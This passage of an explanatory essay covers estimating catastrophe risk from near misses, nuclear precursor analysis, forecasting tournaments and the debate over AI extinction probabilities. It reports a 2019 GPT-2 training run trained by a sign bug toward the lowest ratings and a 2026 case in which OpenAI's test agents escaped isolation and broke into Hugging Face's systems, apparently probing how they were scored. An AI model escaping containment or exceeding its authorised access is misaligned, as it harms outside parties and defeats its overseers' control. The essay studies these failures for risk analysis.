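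| What the mayor knew beforehand | a | s | F multiplied by | q multiplied by | Catastrophe rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little about faults, a lot about barriers | 0.5 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.999 | 3.0 |
| Little about either | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A lot about faults, little about barriers | 100 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A lot about both | 100 | 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.999 | 1.0 |

A caught fault raises the estimated rate when *s* is larger than *a* and lowers it when *s* is smaller. The adviser is therefore right to feel reassured only if the mayor had less evidence about the barriers than about the faults.

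It also matters which barrier caught the fault. Suppose the machine has three barriers in a row, and the mayor's evidence about each is equivalent to one failure in ten trials. The chance that a fault gets past all three is then 1 in 1,000. If the first barrier stops the fault, that chance falls slightly, to about 1 in 1,100. If the fault gets past the first two and the third stops it, the chance rises to about 1 in 330, because the mayor has now seen two barriers fail.

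F and q can also have a common cause. A careless operator has more faults and maintains the barriers badly, much as poor maintenance can cause a reactor's faults to coincide with broken protections. Suppose the mayor is 90% sure that the operator is careful, with a fault rate of 1 in 100 a year and a q of 1 in 1,000. If the operator is careless, both are 1 in 10. A caught fault raises the probability that the operator is careless from 10% to about 50%, so the mayor should trust the barriers less even though one has just worked. The expected catastrophe rate rises fivefold.

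### The reversed reward

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in ways that people liked. Human labellers compared samples of its writing, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and training pushed GPT-2 towards text with a high predicted score. A model that pursues the score alone soon writes gibberish, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from GPT-2's original style:

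**total score = reward − β × drift**

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals evidently cancelled out for the penalty, because the model kept writing natural English while it was being trained towards the lowest ratings. The labellers were told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the story opened innocently.

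The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the same account and suggests a device like Toyota's "Andon cord", which workers can pull to stop the production line when they see a defect. A similar device would have let any labeller stop the training run.

The barriers failed because the checks on the code missed the bug and nobody who could act on it was watching. The run continued until it was complete. No harm followed, mainly because GPT-2 could only write text. It could not have caused a catastrophe whatever its reward, so the bug, though clearly a fault, was hardly a near miss.

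### Two readings of the bug

Participants in a 2020 online discussion asked whether the same mistake could make a far more capable AI pursue the worst possible outcome. Those who were worried argued that the mistake had already happened once, at a major AI company and in an important system. Future developers would probably be more careful, but one participant thought the extra care would reduce the probability only about tenfold.

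The reply was that an AI trained towards the wrong goal would behave badly while it was still too weak to resist, so people would switch it off. One participant who accepted this lowered their probability from about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, to about 1 in 30,000. They had not written down the earlier number before the discussion and had to reconstruct it.

Another participant put the chance of catastrophe at less than one in a million for a system that starts with no knowledge and trains on the reverse of the intended goal. They had made the same mistake many times in their own work, and the system usually learned nothing. Their general distrust of very small probabilities kept them from giving a lower estimate.

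The two sides disagreed mainly about q. The sceptical side expected reversed signs to happen again but doubted that the effects would be large. If both sides put the chance of such a bug in an important system at 1 in 10 (an invented figure), the first participant's estimate of 1 in 30,000 implies a q of 1 in 3,000, and the second's implies a q below 1 in 100,000. Another example of a reversed sign would do little to bring their estimates closer, so it would be more useful to learn how soon people notice such faults and whether they can still stop the system.

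The same formula explains why the news about OpenAI affected people differently. One more case hardly changes the estimate of F for someone who has personally reversed a sign many times, because their *a* is already large. Someone who assumed that a leading laboratory would not make this mistake has a small *a* and could reasonably double or triple their estimate.

The bug supports only half of the claim that such a fault shows early and is switched off. It did show early, since the model learned its new behaviour quickly, but nobody switched the model off before training ended. One person in the discussion noted that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, had learned its games within hours, so a faster system might finish training while an engineer was out of the room. Others answered that people would watch a really important system day and night. That seems likely, and the researchers in 2019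 had little reason to stay awake for an experiment with GPT-2. Their absence is weak evidence about how a company would supervise a dangerous system, though it does show that training sometimes runs unsupervised.

Some people also questioned how bad a reversed goal would be. An AI would produce the worst outcome for people only if it had an accurate description of what they value and worked almost perfectly apart from the reversed sign. A reversed reward may damage a system's abilities as well as its aims. For example, an AI trained to write computer programs might write useless ones. These doubts are another reason for a low q, but they apply less to faults that leave the system's abilities intact.

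### What later training methods change

The one-in-a-million estimate was for a system that starts from nothing and acquires its abilities and its goal together. The same participant thought the bug more plausible in a system that was already very capable when its makers inserted a goal, but doubted that AI would be built that way. Today's language models are closer to this second case than a blank system is, because they first learn from huge amounts of text and only afterwards train on human preferences. GPT-2 did too, which is why it could write fluent obscene stories so soon. A capable model with a reversed reward would spend less time being both badly behaved and weak, which raises q, though not by much if the bad behaviour were still as obvious as it was in 2019.

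Some later methods also have no separate reward whose sign a programmer could reverse. *FlipGuard* (2024) contrasts standard reinforcement learning, which uses an explicit reward score, with direct preference optimisation, where the reward is implicit in how much more likely the trained model is than a fixed reference model to give an answer. Training widens the gap in this implicit reward between preferred and rejected answers.

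This removes one way of making the mistake, but someone could still swap the labels on the preferred and rejected answers. The penalty for drift is already part of the method's formula, so in theory that single swap would train the model towards rejected answers while keeping its language fluent, which took two reversals in 2019. But many rejected answers are only slightly worse than the preferred ones, and a model trained on them might just be unhelpful.

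Automatic checks can share the fault they are supposed to catch. *FlipGuard* proposes a way to stop training from making a model's answers worse, as measured by the reward. If the reward has the wrong sign, bad answers would pass a check based on it. A person who reads a few samples does not depend on the reward and would notice at once, as the researchers did when they woke up.

### Nuclear precursors

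Nuclear regulators have a formal method for estimating how close a near miss came to a disaster. A committee that reviewed Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study in 1978 recommended applying the study's methods to real events. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident.

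The programme starts from the reports that plant owners must file when something goes wrong. If a fault has shut the reactor down, the analyst takes a computer model of that plant, built from event trees and fault trees, and sets the probability of the fault to 1. The analyst also treats equipment that was out for repair as failed, along with equipment that did fail. Everything else keeps its ordinary chance of failing, even if it worked during the event. The model then gives the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that such an event would end with a damaged core.

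For example, suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power while one of its two backup generators is under repair, and the second generator starts without further trouble. If such a generator fails to start 5% of the time, and operators then fail 2% of the time to restore power before the core overheats, the conditional probability of overheating is 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000. (These figures are invented.) The analyst uses the 5% failure rate even though the generator started, because it could have failed.

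When an inspector finds broken safety equipment before it has been needed, the analyst instead estimates how much the probability of core damage rose while the equipment was out of order. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally defines an event as a precursor if either number is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

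The highest conditional probability of core damage on the NRC's list is 0.4, for a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama on 22 March 1975. An engineer was using a candle to look for air leaks around a cable opening in a wall, and the flame set the cables on fire. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and operators could no longer monitor the core's power. They kept the core cool with pumps meant for other purposes.

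| Event | What went wrong | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, 1975 | A cable fire disabled the emergency cooling | 4 in 10 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | Faulty instruments showed enough water while the steam generators boiled dry | 3 in 10 |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Cracks and damage in the lid of the reactor vessel, with possible faults in the emergency cooling | 6 in 1,000 |
| Davis-Besse, 1977 | A pressure relief valve stuck open | 1 in 1,000 |

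The last event in the table was a specific warning of the accident at Three Mile Island eighteen months later, when a relief valve also stuck open and the operators misread what was happening.

Precursor analysis takes F from experience, since faults are common enough to count, and q from a model. The sum of the conditional probabilities is the number of core melts to expect from those faults. For the significant precursors from 1973 to 1979, the sum is about 0.96. American commercial plants had one core melt in those years, at Three Mile Island, which is not on the list because it was more than a precursor. The agreement is encouraging but fragile, because Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco contribute 0.7 of the 0.96. For 1980 to 2002 the sum is only 0.06, and there have been no significant precursors since.

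The result depends on what the model includes. NRC analysts search for overlapping faults no more than a year back, and owners do not usually have to report the failure of a single backup when another is available. Most of the plant models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, even though Browns Ferry, the most dangerous event on the list, was such a fire. Analysts judge those risks from other documents.

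### Why near misses reassure people

Without a method like the NRC's, people often treat a lucky escape as a success rather than as luck. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission. The mission succeeded in one version of the story, failed in another, and escaped failure only by chance in a third. The lucky manager received about the same ratings as the successful one, and much better ratings than the one whose mission failed.

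In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked two groups to choose between a safer and a riskier option. Both groups saw statistics on how often the equipment failed, but only one also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish felt risk from calculated risk.

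Under the formula for F and q, people are sometimes right to feel safer after a near miss. If nobody knows whether a barrier works and it then stops a fault, the estimated risk should fall. But in these experiments the escapes depended on chance and the participants already had failure statistics, so a few lucky outcomes should hardly have changed their view of the danger. It is a mistake to count luck as a barrier, because it can't be relied on the next time.

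The effect of a near miss depends on how people describe it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines decisions about hurricanes and about an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took fewer precautions if they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Two organisations can draw opposite lessons from the same event, so the number of near misses in a record is a poor guide to how worried the people involved will be.

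*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, by the organisational researchers March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), describes this ambiguity. A near collision between two aircraft is evidence both that collisions can happen and that pilots and controllers can prevent them. The paper discusses two ways an organisation can learn from so few cases. It can examine one event in much greater detail, looking at every decision and every point of view. It can also imagine what might have happened if things had gone slightly differently, which the NRC's programme does with numbers.

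Both methods have weaknesses. A detailed study of one event gives many observations, but they are not independent, and they show more about how this fault developed than about how often such faults occur. Imagined histories depend on what the people imagining them consider possible. March and colleagues add that an organisation needs its members to agree on an interpretation and needs that interpretation to be right, and these aims can conflict. For example, a company may settle on a comforting account of a near miss because everyone can accept it.

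### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Even if near misses are useful evidence, a minor accident may not be a warning of a major one. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in 1931 that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 similar accidents cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. If his famous ratio holds, q in the formula is 1 in 330, and an employer who halves the number of small accidents should also halve the number of serious ones.

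Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele objected that nobody could check the ratio, because Heinrich's original records were no longer available. They also questioned whether small and large accidents have the same causes. Heinrich's ratio was for accidents of the same kind, but many employers applied it to everything that went wrong at work.

A hypothetical factory shows why this fails. Its workers slip 1,000 times a year, and each slip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone. The factory also has one gas leak a year, with a 1 in 20 chance of a fatal explosion. The expected number of fatal accidents per year is therefore 0.01 from slips and 0.05 from leaks. Halving the number of slips would cut total accidents by almost half but the risk of a fatal accident by only about 8%.

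Something similar happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had treated its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Fewer falls and cuts were not evidence about whether a tower would overfill with flammable liquid.

Nuclear precursors are better evidence than ordinary injuries because each one is a step towards the same outcome, a damaged core. But counting them can mislead, because a few can carry most of the risk. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years of the programme. Two of them, both losses of outside power, carried about 65% of the total risk. Preventing half of the other 72 would have cut the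 number of precursors by almost half but the risk by less than a fifth.

Minor accidents therefore predict major ones when the same chain of events leads to both and the estimator weights each fault by its own q.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A more recent AI fault went much further than the reversed reward. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part.

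The incident is some evidence about F, because agents under test did something that their developer had not authorised. But the 700 agents shared a test environment and exchanged messages, so their faults were not independent. For an estimate of the fault rate they count as one event, like the three reactor cores that a single tsunami destroyed at Fukushima.

The intrusion is more informative about q. The agents' isolation failed, and OpenAI traced the attack to them only a week after it ended, so the discovery cannot have ended it. An estimator should therefore trust both isolation and monitoring less than before, at least for systems of this kind, just as with a fault that gets past two of the mayor's three barriers. Someone who already expected capable agents to escape from weak test environments would have less to revise.

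The reason the damage stopped where it did is harder to interpret. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them. An attack with a limited aim may end once the aim is met, without anyone stopping it. If that happened here, the absence of a larger disaster would be evidence about what such agents tend to aim for, which affects how many serious faults to expect, but not evidence that the barriers would hold against agents with other aims. A forecaster who revised an estimate after the incident would need to state separate figures for the fault rate, isolation and detection, because OpenAI can repair a test environment without changing what its agents try to do.

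## Whether a risk without precedent can be given a probability

Developers can count how often an AI system breaks out of a test environment, but AI has never caused human extinction, so any probability for that has to be based on something other than past cases. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no other basis is good enough for governments to rely on.

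Narayanan and Kapoor don't object when researchers or companies make such forecasts. Governments are different because they can restrict what people do, and they owe those people an explanation. If a government stopped developers from publishing their AI models openly, for example, the businesses that use those models would bear much of the cost and could ask where the probability came from. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody could give them a good answer.

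### Records, theories and judgement

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with a record of similar cases. This works well for car insurance, where choosing a different set of past drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable class for extinction caused by AI. They concede that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", because the reference class problem arises for every event, but they consider AI an extreme case. Others have proposed extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. In their view, none of these provides any information about whether someone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

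That claim is too strong if similarity is a matter of degree, as they concede, because even a distant reference class should then provide weak evidence. The evidence may still be too weak to use, since Freitas-Groff's priors from such classes ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds. He can be this precise because he knows the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel, and the only uncertainty is which bust contains it. Astronomers can do something similar for asteroids, but researchers have no reliable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Some have estimated the computing power AGI would need by assuming it is about the same as a human brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far shakier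 than the ones about asteroids, and the assumptions don't address the loss of control at all.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". People may know more than they can explain, but their intuition still has to draw on some record or theory, and it will be poor if those are poor.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong. Ord and colleagues used retraction rates to estimate the chance that a safety argument is wrong, but they had no similar way to estimate the danger if it is.

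### What a track record can show

People often trust a forecaster who can't fully explain an estimate but has usually been right. Tournaments measure forecasters' accuracy with scoring rules. Under the *logarithmic rule*, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below 0. The *Brier rule* counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast probability, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the forecast scores −0.22 under the logarithmic rule and 0.04 under the Brier rule. If it doesn't happen, the scores are −1.61 and 0.64.

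Neither rule heavily penalizes overestimates of tiny probabilities. Suppose an event with a one in a million chance doesn't happen. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who said one in a million scores almost exactly 0, and one who said 1% scores −0.01. The second estimate was 10,000 times too high, but its penalty is less than a twentieth of the penalty for giving 80% to an event that happened.

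Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that it never reports a probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier rule.

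The numbers are so large because only one event in 100 has a true probability below 1%, and even on those events F does only slightly better. If G's lowest forecast is ε, F's average advantage over all events is about ε²/4 under the logarithmic rule and ε³/3 under the Brier rule. For a floor of 1%, that is 0.000025 and 0.0000003. Luck typically changes the score of a single forecast by about 0.5 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second, so it takes an enormous number of forecasts to average out. (Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are only rough orders of magnitude. A fuller calculation gives about two billion and two trillion.)

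The example also assumes that F and G forecast *different* events. This causes most of the difficulty, because one of them may get luckier questions. If they answered the same questions, they would get identical scores on 99% of them, and luck on those questions would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they say nobody could detect a habit of overestimating small risks, since a tournament with many questions about unlikely events could do so.

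Doing well in such a tournament would still be weak evidence that a forecaster's estimate of AI risk is accurate, because skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) also note in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that it is hard to find near-term events that can stand in for the long-run outcome.

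The logarithmic rule penalises underestimates much more harshly. A forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this pushes uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range. However, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the arithmetic mean of the range. The highest figures dominate this mean, as with Freitas-Groff's classes, but it is the right average for someone who doesn't know which figure is correct.

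### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, which the organisers describe in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). Some participants were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and disease. The others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of forecasting the near future. Participants made their own estimates, explained them, discussed them in teams, and could earn money by persuading others.

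Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that "extinction" meant the world's population falling below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant an event that killed more than 10% of people within five years. The table gives the estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

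The medians differ by a factor of eight, but people within each group also disagreed widely. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median.

Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, so the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. This encourages accuracy if careful thought brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either condition holds for AI. They also point out that anyone in a future tournament could start from this one's medians, which would make the forecasts more alike without making them more accurate.

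*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. The researchers write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they had looked for confirmation of what they already believed, since they had little reason to fear that events would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were.

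The format may also have been partly responsible. Some participants complained that they had to discuss complicated subjects in slow written threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group. The effective altruism movement takes existential risk very seriously, and 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

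The wording of a question can affect an estimate more than expertise does. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey in which members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median was 5%. In a follow-up, respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and filled in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000th of the earlier figure. The examples may have caused some of this change, and people who work with probabilities may be less easily swayed. But at least one of the two medians must be extremely inaccurate.

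The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Even good evidence might not bring the groups much closer. If both see a result that they consider ten times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't, the sceptics should move to about 1.2% and the concerned group to about 71%. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements came from broader differences in worldview that had little to do with AI.

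### How the nearer forecasts turned out

By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened. The first three rows cover standard tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

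| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on the MMLU test | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on the QuALITY test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results reflect the same faster progress, so they should count as little more than one surprise. The averages suggest a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. If the results were independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios would give about 65 to 1.

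The experts were about as accurate as the other group across all the questions with known outcomes. Both groups expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, but taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

Other forecasters have done better on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The actual best score was 40.7%. The forecasters were fairly close on most of the other tests, though they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

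The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concluded from recent test results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. By June 2026, the two groups largely agreed about when AGI would arrive. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Both dates are for a demanding definition, under which AI does better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

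These results are much weaker evidence about extinction than about AI progress. The probability that AGI causes extinction by 2100 is the probability that someone builds it in time, multiplied by the probability that it then causes extinction. Test scores are evidence mainly about the first probability. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.225%, and at 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. The experts who answered gave 2% and 6%. Even if the superforecasters were badly wrong about when AGI will arrive, correcting that mistake would raise their estimate only about fourfold. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after AGI arrives, and mathematics tests don't measure that.

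The resolved questions are also weak evidence of anyone's skill with very small probabilities. A forecaster who gives 2.3% to many independent events should expect about one in 43 of them to happen, so the Olympiad result alone doesn't show that the superforecasters' low estimates are generally too low. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and how worried they were about long-term risk.

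### Replies to the case against numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the probability of an AI disaster at only 15%. Experts were bewildered, because most of them would consider 15% alarming. But they could see the disagreement only because Khan gave a number. If she had said that the risk was low, they might have agreed without realising that she meant something very different. A number also makes it easier to ask someone why their estimate has changed.

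Philip Tetlock has argued that few events are as unique as they look. No country had ever left the euro by 2015, but Tetlock said a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a country withdrawing from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency, all of which had happened before. A forecaster could use these reference classes for different parts of the question, such as how often similar negotiations fail and how often failure leads to withdrawal. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the approach may work for politics, but consider extinction caused by AI far more unusual.

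*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* splits the risk into seven steps adapted from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. They include whether advanced AI that can plan is feasible, whether people have strong incentives to build it, whether systems that seek power get deployed, and whether humans fail to stop them. Some of these steps have useful precedents, such as the many cases of companies adopting a profitable technology despite its dangers, but there are no cases of humans fighting a superintelligence. Splitting up the risk therefore shows which steps lack evidence, but it can't provide that evidence.

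Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also produce a misleading total. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. As titotal recounts, Silver named six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who survives the first stage is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances at the later stages should rise. If Trump's chances had risen to 80% at each of the remaining five stages, the total would have been about 16%. With seven steps, the total is 0.8% if each has a 50% chance and 21% if each has an 80% chance, so moderate disagreements about each step can explain a large disagreement about the total.

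Even if all these estimates are unreliable, the true risk isn't necessarily low. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why forecasts may be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasts may be too low, because they think that people who want restrictions should have to justify them. That may be a good rule for making laws, but it isn't evidence that extinction is unlikely.

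Ignorance isn't a reason for a high estimate either. In an example from titotal, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a huge eruption in the next 50 years, because a lower figure would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his is about 700 times too high.

A government that rejects all probability estimates still has to decide whether to restrict AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. This is an unquantified judgement about which of two risks is larger, and it needs the same kind of support as the estimates they reject.

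### Deciding without a single number

One alternative is to give a range. The mayor's advisers might agree only that the yearly chance of the machine destroying the city lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. A range shows their disagreement, but somebody still has to choose its ends. If one end is zero, it stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds and zero times anything is zero.

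Analysts can also show how opinions are distributed within the range. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* does this with estimates from specialists who reviewed Carlsmith's report. Their median implied a 9.15% chance of existential catastrophe. A curve fitted to their answers suggests that about 10% of such experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% above 27%. This is more informative than the median alone, but it describes the opinions of a small group of AI safety researchers, so it doesn't mean that the true risk has a 10% chance of being above 17%.

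As with the £1 million inspection of the machine, the mayor often needs to know only whether the probability is above the point where a precaution pays for itself. If the precaution costs C and removes a share *r* of the risk of a loss L, this break-even probability is

**p = C / (r × L)**

Suppose losing the city would cost £100 billion. A second shutdown system would cost £2 million a year and remove 80% of the risk, so it pays for itself if the yearly probability of disaster is above 1 in 40,000. Banning the machine would remove all the risk but cost the city £50 million a year in lost benefits. The table shows the expected yearly cost of each choice in millions of pounds, including the expected loss from disaster.

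| Yearly chance of disaster | Do nothing | Second shutdown system | Ban the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 4 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 22 | 50 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 202 | 50 |

The advisers' estimates can differ by a factor of 1,000 and still support the same recommendation, the shutdown system. At the lowest estimate, it costs about £1.9 million a year more than doing nothing, and at the highest it saves £78 million. The ban costs more than the shutdown system at every estimate in the range, and becomes the cheapest choice only when the probability is above about 1 in 420.

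If another adviser says 1 in 100, no choice does well across the whole range of estimates. The mayor then has to decide how seriously to take that adviser, so the reasons behind the number matter again. The mayor might also prefer to pay more than these averages suggest, because a city that loses £100 billion at once may never recover.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this general approach for AI. They want policies that are compatible with many estimates of the risk and "helpful even if the risk is negligible". The second condition excludes the mayor's shutdown system, which would waste money if the risk were negligible. People can support a policy that meets it, such as better cybersecurity, without agreeing on a probability. But such policies may not be enough if the risk is high, so choosing only among them would amount to assuming that it is low.

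Break-even reasoning is harder to apply to extinction. People disagree about how bad extinction would be, and anyone who treats the loss as infinite is open to Pascal's mugging. Even with a finite loss, the effect of a policy may be as uncertain as the risk. Suppose a policy costs $10 billion, and a government counts extinction as 8 billion deaths at $1 million each. If the policy removes a tenth of the risk, it breaks even at a probability of 1 in 80,000, far below both medians for AI extinction in the tournament. If it removes only one part in 10,000, the break-even probability is 1.25%, which lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. And if the policy would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do, no probability of extinction could justify it.
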